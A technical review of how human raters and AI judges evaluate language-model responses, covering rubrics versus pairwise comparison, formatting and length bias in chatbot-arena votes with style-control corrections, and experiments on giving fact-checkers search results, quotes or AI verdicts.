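GPT-5.4, used as an LLM judge on the same documents, gave excellent documents more positive points than intermediate ones (10.3 against 9.4) but also deducted more (3.0 against 1.9). Excellent documents therefore had a lower net score than intermediate ones (7.3 against 7.5). With deductions, GPT-5.4's rubric scores put excellent above intermediate in 37% of tasks, and without them in 83%. For the human lawyers, removing deductions raised that share only from 57% to 63%.

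If the deductions were justified, the excellent documents contained more faults as well as more analysis, and the rubric scores reflected real differences. A client who relies on a memo with an invented clause may be worse off than one with a shorter, accurate memo, and a lawyer who spends two minutes on a pair could easily miss that clause. The study doesn't show whether this happened often, because nobody checked the deductions against the documents.

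The evidence for the intended order is limited. The lawyer with over 30 years of practice judged whether this kind of variation was realistic, and GPT-5.4, told not to reward verbosity by itself, preferred the higher of two neighboring levels in 69 and 67 of 100 comparisons. Prompting for quality may also leave stylistic traces that a judge can recognize without following the argument. All eight language models that Yang and colleagues tested as judges did better with comparisons than with rubrics, and Claude Opus 4.8 chose the higher level in 89.0% of comparisons, far more often than the lawyers. That could reflect careful reading or recognition of those stylistic traces.

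JudgmentBench is therefore strong evidence against using these 30 rubrics to rank these documents, but much weaker evidence about expert rubrics in general. Yang and colleagues concede that a different set of rubrics might have done better. They also note that the tasks leave out areas such as criminal, family and immigration law, and that all the lawyers worked under US conventions.

Yang and colleagues suggest two explanations for the advantage of comparison that would apply more widely. People may find it easier to tell two things apart than to score one alone, and legal work has qualities, such as persuasive force, that lawyers recognize but can't list in advance. Research on other subjects gives the first explanation some support. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts made aesthetic judgments both in pairs and with scores from 1 to 5. Each expert's ranking correlated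 with the group's at 0.777 to 0.923 for pairs and 0.714 to 0.870 for ratings. The share of ratings that were either 1 or 5 ranged from 10% for one expert to 81% for another. Such differences in personal scale can't explain the JudgmentBench result, though, because each lawyer scored all three levels of a task and a strict lawyer would have marked all three down. In *LegalBench2*, Guha (2026) argues that much legal work is better or worse, not right or wrong, and that experts may reasonably disagree about which answer is better. Such work doesn't fit evaluations that treat answers as simply correct or incorrect, and Guha includes evaluations with rubrics in that group.

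### The case for rubrics

Nagl calls pairwise comparison the strongest challenge to rubrics, but only for ranking answers. He objects that the prompts raised or lowered all six qualities together and that nobody had validated the rubrics against graded answers. Real answers differ in which issues they cover, and rubrics are designed to capture those differences. Yang and colleagues partly answered the first objection by generating documents that were strong in some respects and weak in others. GPT-5.4 still did better with comparisons (a win rate of 0.58) than with rubrics (0.45), but they did not repeat this test with lawyers.

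Nagl also argues that a bare preference comes without reasons, feedback, or a grade that stays the same when the other answers change. This matters a great deal for an exam, where a student can contest the result, but less for training a reward model, which requires only a record of which response is better. A developer who wants to find out why raters chose a response would still need the reasons.

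Rubrics have done well on legal exams, though not with every model. Nagl reports on *GradeLegal* (2026), in which Abdullah Al Zubaer and colleagues had GPT-5 grade German students' answers, 71 from criminal-law papers written at home and 16 from a public-law mock exam. They measured its agreement with human graders by weighted kappa. With only the question and the answer, agreement was 0.31 on criminal law and 0.58 on public law. Adding a sample solution and the grading scheme raised it to 0.60 and 0.91, and the scheme helped more than the solution did. The same additions lowered the agreement of GPT-5.1.

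In a study that Nagl also reviews, Cope and colleagues compared GPT-5's grades with the professor's grades for 205 student scripts from four US law-school finals. The correlation was 0.78 to 0.93 when GPT-5 had a condensed version of the professor's rubric and 0.66 to 0.80 when it had only an open prompt. Comparing scripts in pairs with the rubric did no better than scoring them one by one.

The choice of reference probably explains part of the difference from JudgmentBench. If the professor graded with the rubric, a grader who has the rubric has an advantage. In JudgmentBench, the reference was a quality level that correlated closely with length, which favored any method sensitive to length. Both exam studies also tested a language model, and its success with a rubric doesn't show that human raters would apply one well.

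In another German study that Nagl reviews, two groups graded the same public-law mock exam, one with a grading scheme and one without. On a scale from 0 to 18, the spread between graders was 2.94 points with the scheme and 5.25 without it. This is some evidence that a grading scheme makes human graders more consistent, though not necessarily more accurate.

Raters could also use a rubric while comparing. Yang and colleagues suggest this as a next step, and *RubricBench* (2026) comes close to testing it. Two experienced raters judged 100 pairs of responses, once with human-written rubrics and once with rubrics generated by a Gemini model. They chose the correct response 92.0% of the time with the human rubrics and 61.0% with the generated ones. They were not tested without a rubric, so the results don't show whether having one helps. The human rubrics also came from the same benchmark as the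 reference labels, so their criteria may have already favored the correct responses, raising the 92.0% figure.

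## Removing or equalizing formatting and length

Yang and colleagues could estimate how much length swayed the lawyers only because they lengthened the weaker documents and asked them again. Most developers collect labels once, from responses that already differ in length, headings and bold text. They can strip the formatting or pair responses of similar length before raters see them. Or they can show the responses unchanged and correct the votes afterwards, by estimating how much formatting and length helped each response and subtracting that effect. Public leaderboards usually correct the votes, so most of the evidence comes from them.

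### Formatting and length in French votes

The French government runs a public chatbot arena called Compar:IA. A visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models side by side, continues the conversation if they like, and picks a winner or declares a tie. *What Wins a Vote?*, co-written by Simonas Zilinskas, who works on the arena, analyzes 137,293 French-language votes with a clear winner. It reconstructs the text each voter had seen when voting, because 11% of the conversations continued afterward.

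They then estimated how the odds of winning (the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing) differed when one reply had more of some feature than the other. The estimates account for which models wrote the replies, so a strong model that happens to use a lot of bold text doesn't by itself make bold text look effective. Each figure is for a difference of one standard deviation:

| Feature | Alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language too |
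|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

In an otherwise even contest, 19% higher odds means winning about 54% of the time instead of 50%. The estimates shrink from left to right because the features tend to occur together. A reply with many lists usually also has bold text and more words, and the regression divides the effect among them.

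Length was associated with 8.3% higher odds in the full analysis, which probably understates its importance. When Zilinskas and colleagues analyzed only length and formatting features, length had the largest coefficient. That coefficient shrank once they added measures of language, one of which (the share of distinct words in a reply) automatically falls as a reply gets longer. Extra length also mattered much more among short replies (+44.6%) than among long ones (+6.3%).

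Length also appears to be the stronger cue in other datasets. For *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on about 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, treating the answer with more net votes as preferred. Preference correlated with both length and the amount of Markdown (the simple markup that produces headings, lists and bold text), but more strongly with length. Early in training, the model picked the preferred answer 82% of the time when that answer was longer and 57% when it was shorter. It learned the length cue almost immediately and needed millions more examples to learn the exceptions. Forum votes on human answers differ greatly from ratings of AI responses, but these training results are still a useful warning.

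Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes an arena inside a chat application, where users compare two replies in the middle of an ordinary conversation. A reply 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

The bold text in Compar:IA's replies also mattered less in longer conversations. It was associated with 30.1% higher odds when the voter had seen one exchange and 7.4% when the voter had seen several. Perhaps seeing a model handle follow-up questions gives voters better evidence. But users decide whether to continue, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

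### Correcting the votes afterwards

The usual correction, style control, comes from LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the group behind Chatbot Arena, the best-known site of this kind. It adds terms for style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f\,\Delta_f\Big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models, $\Delta_f$ is the difference between their replies in feature $f$, and $\gamma_f$ is the weight of that feature, which is the same for every model. Without the sum, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula. The regression estimates the strengths and weights together, and the leaderboard ranks models by strength alone.

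LMSYS used length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages as features. For each feature, it divided the difference between the two replies by their total, so 20 tokens against 40 gives 0.33 and 500 against 520 gives 0.02. Length had the largest weight (0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold). Zilinskas and colleagues didn't divide by the total, so their figures aren't comparable with these.

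An invented example shows how the correction can reverse a ranking. Suppose model F uses a lot of bold text, model P writes plainly, and they meet 10,000 times:

| | Votes | Wins for F |
|---|---|---|
| Both replies equally bold | 2,000 | 960 (48.0%) |
| F's reply one standard deviation bolder | 8,000 | 4,190 (52.4%) |
| All votes | 10,000 | 5,150 (51.5%) |

Without style control, F's strength exceeds P's by ln(5,150/4,850) = 0.060. Arenas multiply strengths by 400/ln 10, or about 174, to get Elo ratings, so F leads by 10 points. With style control, the difference in strength is the one between equally bold replies, ln(960/1,040) = −0.080, so F trails by 14 points. The weight for bold is ln(4,190/3,810) + 0.080 = 0.175, or 19% higher odds, the same as Compar:IA's estimate for bold among the formatting features.

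F's rating fell by 24 points. This matches the calculation 174 × 0.175 × 0.8 ≈ 24, where 0.8 is how many standard deviations more bold text F's replies had than P's, on average. In general, a model loses roughly the weight of each feature times how much more of that feature its replies have, on average, than its opponents' replies. This explains why, in *What Wins a Vote?*, the change in a model's rating after style control correlated at r = −0.98 with its average amount of formatting. As Zilinskas and colleagues point out, the correlation confirms that the adjustment works as designed. It would be close to −1 whether or not formatting had misled anyone.

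The corrected ratings on Compar:IA stayed close to the originals overall (a correlation of 0.985 when the correction covered only formatting), but Mistral Large 2512 fell from 3rd to 24th and GPT-5.3 rose from 45th to 27th. When the correction also covered length and language, 36 of the 116 models moved at least ten places. Presumably many models have nearly equal ratings, so a small change in rating can move a model past a dozen others. The moves were even larger on the live leaderboard, which uses different data and applies style control by default. On July 27, 2026, switching the control on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium 2508 from 2nd to 28th.

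### Bias or quality

In the invented example, voters may have taken F's bold text for a sign of care. If so, the correction is right and P is the better model. But F may have used bold text mainly for questions with several parts, and won those because it answered every part while P skipped some. In that case, F deserved its lead. The votes and the regression would be the same either way.

LMSYS gave a similar example for length. A model that works through a reasoning problem step by step writes a longer answer and is more likely to get it right, so controlling for length removes some of the credit for reasoning.

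Zilinskas and colleagues looked for evidence to separate the two explanations and found none. Models that used more formatting had higher ratings before the correction (r = 0.60), which fits both explanations. They also compared the rankings with seven tests of capability that don't depend on votes. If formatting were only a bias, removing its effect should bring the ranking closer to those tests, but the correlation fell slightly on all seven. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and covered 38 of the models, it went from 0.717 to 0.703, and to 0.635 when the correction also covered length and language. All seven intervals for the formatting correction include zero, so these drops don't show that the correction made the ranking worse. Benchmarks in science, mathematics and programming may also miss much of what Compar:IA's visitors want from an assistant. GPT-5.3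 wasn't among the 38 models, so its jump to first place remains unchecked. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings, which seems right since nobody knows which is more accurate.

Style control also corrects only the scores that the leaderboard computes from the labels, not the labels themselves. That is enough for ranking models, but a developer who trains a reward model on the same votes still trains on every vote that went to the wrong response because it looked better. A few such votes can bias the model. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, trained a reward model on data from which they had removed every example with lists. Given the same response with and without a list, it preferred the list version 51% of the time, close to the 50% expected of an unbiased model. When they added biased examples amounting to 0.7% of the data, the figure rose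 to 77.5%. Removing formatted examples didn't always prevent bias, since a model trained on data without bold text still preferred bold responses 57.5% of the time.

There is indirect evidence that a careful protocol reduces style bias in the labels themselves. Wang, Lin and colleagues checked how well their reward models predicted labels from three sources, with and without a correction for style. The correction made a substantial difference for crowd votes from Chatbot Arena and for labels from GPT-4. It made almost none for HelpSteer2, whose trained raters followed written guidelines and had their labels checked for consensus. They suggest that this strict quality control explains the result. The three sets also contained different prompts and responses, so the protocol may not be the whole reason.

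### Changing what raters see

The simplest change is to strip the markup with a short script, so that both responses appear as plain paragraphs. This may also hide which model wrote each response, since *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that each model it covered had a distinctive pattern of Markdown. Raters notice such formatting. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, participants mentioned punctuation and bullet lists among the signs that a language model had worked on a text.

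Alternatively, a developer can give both responses the same kind of formatting. Scale AI's arena shows why this might be necessary. Some models, including OpenAI's o3, didn't consistently return Markdown, and Scale AI showed users their output unchanged. Those models tended to rank lower. When Scale AI controlled for Markdown, o3 moved from 9th to 5th, so its original rank partly reflected how the developer's software delivered the text.

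Adding formatting is riskier than removing it, because it requires deciding what to emphasize. *MDEval* (2025), a benchmark for how well models use Markdown, has a language model rewrite responses in Markdown, with instructions to keep the content the same "if possible". If the rewrite drops a qualification or corrects a wrong number, the label would apply to a response that the assistant never wrote.

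Length is harder to equalize. Cutting the longer response removes content, and lengthening the shorter one may add some, as the lawyers' reversal test illustrated. Researchers can instead select pairs that already match. *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025) had 99 people compare fact-checking articles by humans and language models, using pairs chosen so that average lengths differed by only about 5%. Selection leaves the texts intact, but it discards pairs in which one response covers much more than the other. A reward model trained only on matched pairs would have few examples in which a longer answer is better.

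Timing is another cue. Scale AI displayed both replies as the models generated them, and users tended to prefer the one that took longer to finish. Scale AI guesses that people associate waiting with thoroughness. When Scale AI controlled for loading time, Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking dropped from 2nd to 7th place. Holding both replies back until both are complete would remove the cue, but every rater would wait longer.

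Showing the replies one after the other creates a different problem, because raters may judge the first one more harshly. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), readers chose among three versions of a research abstract, and in two of the study's conditions they picked the first one they saw only 22% of the time, against the 33% expected by chance. The paper attributes this to readers scrutinizing the first version more closely. Side-by-side display avoids this problem, though people may still favor one side. On Compar:IA, the left-hand model won almost exactly half the time (49.94%). But Arena, the company that now runs Chatbot Arena, reports in its *Leaderboard Changelog* a preference for the left-hand model in votes collected during ongoing conversations. In May 2026 it added a term to its regression to account for this preference. Randomizing the sides would also cancel it out over many votes.

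Raters can do worse with a new display, at least at first. Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023), in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, gave six trained raters a more readable layout in which clicking a word highlighted it in the article and in every summary. Average kappa fell from 0.59 to 0.46, and the work took longer. The raters had used the old layout for six months, and the new task also asked them to rank several summaries instead of picking one, so the layout may not have caused the decline. Agreement recovered to 0.52 over the last 100 items. All six raters said the highlighting was useful, although one had never used it.

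### Showing raters the same content in two formats

Showing human raters the same response with and without formatting would settle much of this, but few if any published studies have done so. LMSYS said in 2024 that it was looking forward to running randomized trials of length and Markdown, and two years later Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for an experiment that changes the presentation and keeps the content fixed.

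Zhang and colleagues ran the experiment on language models. They took responses that contained a particular kind of formatting, removed it, and asked several models to choose between the two versions, with 200 pairs for each kind. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text in 89.5% of pairs, the one with emoji in 86.75% and the one with a list in 75.75%, counting each tie as half. People might prefer formatting less strongly. In public datasets, preferred and rejected responses differed more in length and formatting when GPT-4 chose between them than when people did, but those comparisons are also observational.

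The human version wouldn't need to be large. If bold text raises a response's chance of winning from 50% to 54%, which is about what Compar:IA's votes suggest, roughly 1,000 independent comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A more useful design would include pairs in which one response has a known error, and add formatting sometimes to the correct response and sometimes to the wrong one. Researchers could then measure how many labels the formatting turns from right to wrong, and whether removing it corrects them. Until someone runs such a test, the claim that plain display improves label accuracy is a reasonable guess.

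### When formatting is part of the answer

The main objection to showing raters plain text is that structure helps readers. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies with 12,201 participants, in which headings, emphasis and similar signals helped people remember and apply the material. Those studies were about learning from instructional material, but structure probably helps someone comparing insurance plans for much the same reasons. If raters see only plain text, the developer doesn't learn which assistant organizes its answers well, and the labels describe responses in a form that users won't see.

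It's best to ask raters about presentation separately. They could first judge the plain versions for correctness and completeness, then see the originals and say which is easier to use. The developer can then decide how much presentation should count. Judgments of content and presentation can't be separated afterward in Compar:IA, because the released data doesn't link votes to voters' stated reasons, such as "clear formatting".

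It probably matters that raters see the plain version first, because the halo effect might bias their ratings even if they answer separate questions. Evidence from language models on whether separate scores reduce format bias is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found weaker format biases in UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored four aspects of each response, such as truthfulness and honesty, and the response with the higher average was preferred. But ArmoRM, a reward model that scores several attributes separately, scored the bold version of an otherwise identical response higher 98% of the time.

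Plain display also breaks some responses. A script that removes asterisks as markup can delete multiplication signs from a formula, and one that collapses spaces can ruin a Python program, which depends on indentation. A flattened table leaves numbers without their columns. If the user asked for a bulleted list, stripping the bullets makes a correct response look as if it ignored the request. In Compar:IA's votes, code blocks went with 13.1% higher odds of winning for programming prompts and 6.1% lower odds for writing prompts. This suggests that voters notice whether formatting suits the task, although Zilinskas and colleagues sorted prompts by keywords and hadn't validated the sorting.

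A developer could strip bold text, headings and emoji from prose answers, leave code and tables as they are, and show the original whenever the prompt asks for a particular format. Once the rules are written, running the script costs almost nothing per label. The main expenses are writing and checking the exceptions, the rater time for a second look at each pair, and any pairs the developer discards to match lengths.

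## Search results and quoted evidence for checking facts

Plain display removes some distractions, but raters still need a source to check a claim such as "water boils at 78 °C in La Paz." Telling them to look things up is evidently not enough, since Hosking and colleagues told crowd workers to use Google or Wikipedia and the workers still missed most factual errors. A protocol can also put search results or quoted passages next to the claim. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind, along with assistants that also gave raters a conclusion.

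### Checking one sentence at a time

The test set had 1,918 sentences from responses that Google's assistant, then called Bard, gave around the start of 2024. Raters came from Prolific, an online marketplace for study participants. They saw the prompt, the response and one target sentence, and judged whether that sentence was accurate. A sentence counted as accurate only if every claim in it was. The reference label for each sentence was the majority judgment of three raters trained in fact-checking.

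Jain and colleagues chose single sentences because reliable reference labels were easier to collect for them than for whole responses. This also removes much of the difficulty of judging long responses. In the pasta example, the rater would be given the sentence about La Paz and know to check it. The results therefore show how well people check a claim once someone has pointed to it, not whether they would have thought to check it.

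The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that DeepMind had fine-tuned to check facts. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web for each one, picked out word-for-word quotes, and explained what they implied. It then rated each claim and, finally, the whole sentence. Jain and colleagues ran the assistant 50 times per sentence and discarded the runs that broke the required format, which left about 33 on average. The most common rating became the verdict, and the share of the remaining runs that gave that rating became the confidence. If 20 of 33 runs rated a sentence accurate, the verdict was "accurate" with 61% confidence.

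On its own, the AI matched the reference label for 87.7% of sentences, while a single unassisted rater matched it for 75.1%. Majority labels from several raters were more accurate than single raters' labels but less accurate than the AI's.

### Leaving the doubtful sentences to people

The AI was much less accurate when its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences (15% of the total) where its confidence was 62% or less, it was right 60.5% of the time, while majority labels from unassisted raters were right 71.3% of the time. Using the raters' labels for those sentences and the AI's for the other 1,638 raised overall accuracy from 87.7% with the AI alone to 89.3%, or about 30 more correct labels.

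This approach works only if the AI's confidence falls when its accuracy does, and if people are more accurate than the AI on the sentences that are hard for it. Jain and colleagues picked the 62% cutoff because it did well on these same sentences, and they acknowledge that they had no separate set of sentences for choosing it. A range of other cutoffs below 74% also beat the AI alone, so the gain probably doesn't depend on that exact cutoff.

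### What each version of the assistant showed

The AI might still help people with the sentences it so often gets wrong, because its sources can be useful even when its conclusion is poor. To test this, Jain and colleagues divided raters into ten separate groups of about 72. Each group used one version of the assistant or none.

The simplest version showed the AI's search queries, with links and short snippets from the results. Another added the quotes the AI had selected as evidence. Six more showed combinations that included the AI's reasoning, its judgments or its confidence, given as both a word and a percentage. The last version, which the paper calls debate, showed two complete outputs without confidence scores, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and one that it wasn't. Every version warned raters that the information could be misleading.

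These are some of the results on the 280 low-confidence sentences:

| What raters saw from the AI | Accuracy of single raters |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% |
| Search results | 68.7% |
| Search results and quotes | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and judgments | 69.8% |
| Debate | 64.9% |

Only search results with quotes led to significantly higher scores than no assistance (p = .023). The six versions with reasoning, judgments or confidence all led to slightly higher scores than no assistance, but none of the differences was significant.

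The paper gives two accuracy figures for the unassisted group, 69.3% in its main chart and 67.3% in its appendix. The lower one is probably correct, because it closely matches the weighted average of the paper's accuracies for sentences the AI got right and wrong (0.605 × 71.3% + 0.395 × 61.5% = 67.4%). The gain from quotes would then be six points instead of four.

The evidence for that gain is moderate. It comes from one of nine comparisons with the unassisted group, and a strict correction for nine tests would require a p-value below about .006. The version with quotes was also not significantly better than the one with search results alone, so the AI's selection of quotes may not have caused the gain.

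All raters, including the unassisted ones, could search the web. The experiment therefore compares people who had to find their own sources with people who also received some. It doesn't measure how much worse raters would do without access to search.

### When the AI was right and when it was wrong

Over-reliance means following an assistant when it is wrong, and so doing worse than without it. To measure it, Jain and colleagues split the sentences by whether the AI's verdict matched the reference label, even for groups that never saw the verdict. A rater's overall accuracy is then

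$$\text{accuracy} = a\,r + (1-a)\,w,$$

where $a$ is the share of sentences the AI gets right (0.605 here), $r$ is the rater's accuracy on those sentences, and $w$ is the rater's accuracy on the rest.

| What raters saw from the AI | AI right ($r$) | AI wrong ($w$) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and judgments | 86% | about 45% |

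The 45% does not appear in the paper, but it follows from the formula and the overall accuracy of 69.8%. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and judgments gained about 15 points of accuracy when the AI was right and lost about 16 when it was wrong. The AI was right on only three-fifths of these sentences, so the gains and losses nearly canceled out, and the overall rise from 61.5% to 64.0% was not significant. Raters who saw only search results and quotes gained eight points when the AI was right and lost nothing when it was wrong.

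The formula also gives a rough idea of when an AI should share its conclusions with raters. If $r$ and $w$ stayed the same on other sentences, showing raters the AI's full reasoning and judgments would beat showing quotes alone only where the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. Above about 76%, the AI's own verdict would be more accurate than that of a rater who saw everything. Sharing the AI's conclusions with raters would therefore be the best option only in the narrow range between those figures. The real values of $r$ and $w$ surely change as sentences get easier, but Jain and colleagues' own data are consistent with this estimate. Giving raters different kinds of help at different confidence levels did no better than using one kind throughout.

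Quotes may be less misleading because they leave the conclusion to the rater. If the AI misreads a correct quote, a rater who sees only the quote can still read it correctly. Jain and colleagues point out that their split can't distinguish this case, because it depends on the AI's final verdict and not on whether the quotes were sound. The quotes also aren't neutral, because they came from the same run as the AI's verdict. If the AI made a mistake in that run, it may have picked quotes that supported the mistake.

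Debate caused no over-reliance, but it also didn't help raters when the AI was right. It put twice as much text on the screen as the next longest version, and raters may have ignored it. DeepMind also hadn't trained the model to argue for both sides, so debate might work better with a model trained for it.

Jain and colleagues repeated three conditions with a bonus that doubled the hourly pay of raters who got at least 80% right. Overall accuracy did not change significantly in any condition, and raters who saw the AI's reasoning and judgments still did much worse than unassisted raters when the AI was wrong. The bonus did raise unassisted raters' accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong, from about 61% to 67.1%. With the bonus, the advantage of quotes over no assistance shrank to 3.5 points and was no longer significant.

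### The benefit disappeared as raters improved

In a later wave, Jain and colleagues gave the full set of sentences to the same pool of raters, who by then had more experience with this task and other teams' fact-checking tasks. The accuracy of single unassisted raters rose from 75.1% in the first wave to 82.7%. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, their accuracy was 74.1%, compared with 67.3% in the ten-group experiment.

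Search results and quotes no longer made a significant difference to these raters. Showing them the AI's complete output, with its reasoning, judgments and confidence, reduced their accuracy on the low-confidence sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = .004). Raters who were already accurate on their own gained less from the AI's sources, but its mistakes could still lower their accuracy just as much.

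Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement to practice. This is plausible, but they report averages for the pool, not each rater's progress, so some of the improvement could come from weaker raters leaving. In either case, a developer can't assume that an assistant that helped in a pilot will still help months later. Training raters might have the same effect as practice and make supplied quotes less useful sooner.

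The practice effect also casts doubt on the paper's highest accuracy, 91.3% on the full set. Jain and colleagues reached it by combining the AI's ratings with the majority of new labels from raters who saw search results and quotes, which they collected between the ten-group experiment and the later wave. With labels from unassisted raters, the combined accuracy was 89.3%. But those unassisted labels came from the first wave, and people from earlier experiments could take part in the one that collected the new labels. Individual raters with quotes were right on 75.1% of the low-confidence sentences, barely above the 74.1% for unassisted raters in the later wave. When both groups worked at the same time, the combined accuracy was 90.3% without assistance and 90.5% with quotes, so most of the two-point gain may have come from experience.

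A developer could detect this by always giving some raters no assistance and regularly comparing the two groups. This wastes little labeling effort, since the unassisted labels are usable too.

Every version of the assistance also increased the time raters spent per sentence. Search results alone took the longest, perhaps because raters had to find the relevant parts themselves. Across all ten groups, raters completed about 14 sentences an hour.

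### Passages compared with no evidence at all

An older experiment includes a comparison missing from DeepMind's. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 Prolific workers to each judge whether 20 claims were true. One group saw only the claims and mostly guessed. A second saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs retrieved by a search model, a third saw a short GPT-3.5 explanation that included its verdict, and a fourth saw both the paragraphs and the explanation. The fifth saw a pair of GPT-3.5 arguments, one for the claim and one against it.

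Workers who saw only the claims were right 59% of the time, compared with 73% for those who also saw the paragraphs and 74% for those who saw the explanation. Workers took 1.01 minutes per claim with the explanation and 2.53 minutes with the paragraphs. At the study's minimum pay of $14 an hour, that is about 24 cents a claim with the explanation and 59 cents with the paragraphs.

The explanations looked like a bargain until Si and colleagues separated the claims that GPT-3.5 had judged correctly from those it hadn't:

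| What workers saw | GPT-3.5 right | GPT-3.5 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

When the explanation was wrong, workers did worse than chance. Showing them the paragraphs as well didn't significantly help, although workers then spent 2.7 minutes on each claim and often cited the paragraphs as their reason. Showing arguments for both sides reduced over-reliance but made workers less accurate when GPT-3.5 was right, as debate did in DeepMind's experiment.

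When workers overruled a wrong explanation, it was most often because the explanation contradicted itself. For instance, GPT-3.5 called a claim false and then gave facts that supported it. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, which would leave raters with fewer clues that an explanation is wrong.

The gain from the paragraphs (14 points) is more than twice the gain from quotes in DeepMind's experiment (6 points), probably in part because DeepMind's unassisted raters could search for themselves. The paragraph experiment also used claims that other crowd workers had written from Wikipedia pages to fool people, so a search of Wikipedia was very likely to find the answer. The ten paragraphs contained every sentence needed to check the claim 81.5% of the time, and accuracy was lower when they didn't. A claim in an AI response may have no such page to check it against.

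Together, the two studies are fairly good evidence for showing raters sources and hiding the AI's conclusion, at least when the AI is often wrong and the raters are new to the task. Current models are far stronger than GPT-3.5 and would mislead raters less often, but that doesn't make their wrong explanations easier to spot.

### Search rules in a large labeling project

Large labeling projects have adopted search more because it is common sense than because of this kind of evidence. HelpSteer3 only encouraged raters to search, but *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) required them to use a search engine for any pair that involved checking facts. Raters could also consult language models, as long as they made the final decision themselves.

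Skywork AI, a Chinese company, used the resulting labels to guide language models that labeled a much larger collection of public preference data. Fewer than 20 trained raters did the human labeling, with help from some of the paper's authors. Labeling a pair took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70.

Liu and colleagues tested their protocol by having the same raters label three similar sets of pairs in three ways, and training a reward model on each set. They started from a model that averaged 71.0 on a collection of benchmarks:

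| What raters had | Average score of the reward model |
|---|---|
| Conversation and responses only | 71.4 |
| Also a description of the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| Also the full protocol, with search engines and language models | 74.2 |

The description came from language models and included guidelines for judging that particular pair. The step to the full protocol added 2.1 points, the largest gain of the three, but it introduced search, language models, code checks and detailed rules together, so we can't tell from this how much search contributed. The sets also contained different pairs. Liu and colleagues had checked beforehand that reward models trained on the three sets scored within 0.6 points of one another, so the choice of pairs could explain the 0.4-point gain from the simplest protocol.

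The scores measure reward models, so they are only indirect evidence of label accuracy. A better reward model suggests better labels, but a protocol could also raise benchmark scores by making labels more consistent, or by teaching the reward model the preferences that the benchmarks reward.

Liu and colleagues compared labels directly in another test, in which people and models relabeled some of the verified pairs. People without language models matched the original labels on 81% of the objective pairs, such as those about facts, math or code. Language models combined with human checks matched on 87%, and on 93% when the models also saw similar examples that people had labeled. But the original raters had used language models too, so this test favors methods that do the same.

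To save time, Liu and colleagues also had language models check many objective pairs in advance and mark each response correct or incorrect. Raters had these verdicts available when they read the responses. This resembles the versions of DeepMind's assistant that caused over-reliance, though Skywork's raters had more training and the models were newer. If raters followed a model's mistakes, the later test would have counted those mistakes as correct, because it used the raters' labels as its standard. Checking some of the pairs without AI would have shown whether that happened.

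### Search for LLM judges

LLM judges have the same trouble with facts as human raters, and search can help them too. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that first decides whether a response needs its facts, code or math checked. For facts, it splits the response into separate claims, rewrites each to make sense on its own, and searches the web for support. A language model then compares the two responses using these results. If no tool seems useful, the system uses an ordinary judge without tools.

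The factual test used 100 questions. GPT-4o mini wrote two answers to each, and the researchers inserted one to three errors by hand into one of them. The two answers had similar style and length, so a judge had to rely mostly on the facts. GPT-4o with a simple prompt picked the more accurate answer 63% of the time, and 81% with the tools. With a longer prompt that told it to write its own answer first, it scored 78% without tools and 80% with them. The longer prompt alone therefore gave nearly all the benefit of search, probably because writing an answer made the model recall the facts it needed.

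The tools' effect on other kinds of responses varied:

- On hard programming problems, where running the code can expose a wrong solution, accuracy with the longer prompt rose from 38% to 72%. The baseline was below chance because the judges preferred the incorrect solutions, which GPT-4 had written, to the correct ones from the original dataset.
- On simple programming problems, where judges without tools already scored above 97%, the tools lowered accuracy by up to 9 points.
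- On the grade-school math problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, the longer prompt did better without tools. On another set of math problems, tools raised its accuracy from 87.9% to 92.6%.

Giving GPT-4o a search tool and a code interpreter left its accuracy about the same or lowered it, and the model more often returned answers in a format that the software couldn't read. Findeis and colleagues conclude that the model needed their step-by-step system to use the tools well. Newer models have had much more training with tools and may not need the system.

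### From single sentences to whole responses

Findeis and colleagues also had three people compare the same 100 pairs of factual answers. They called 18% of the pairs a tie and picked the more accurate answer in 76.8% of the rest, so they chose correctly in only about 63% of all judgments. The answers were only about five to eight sentences long, and AI assistants often write much more.

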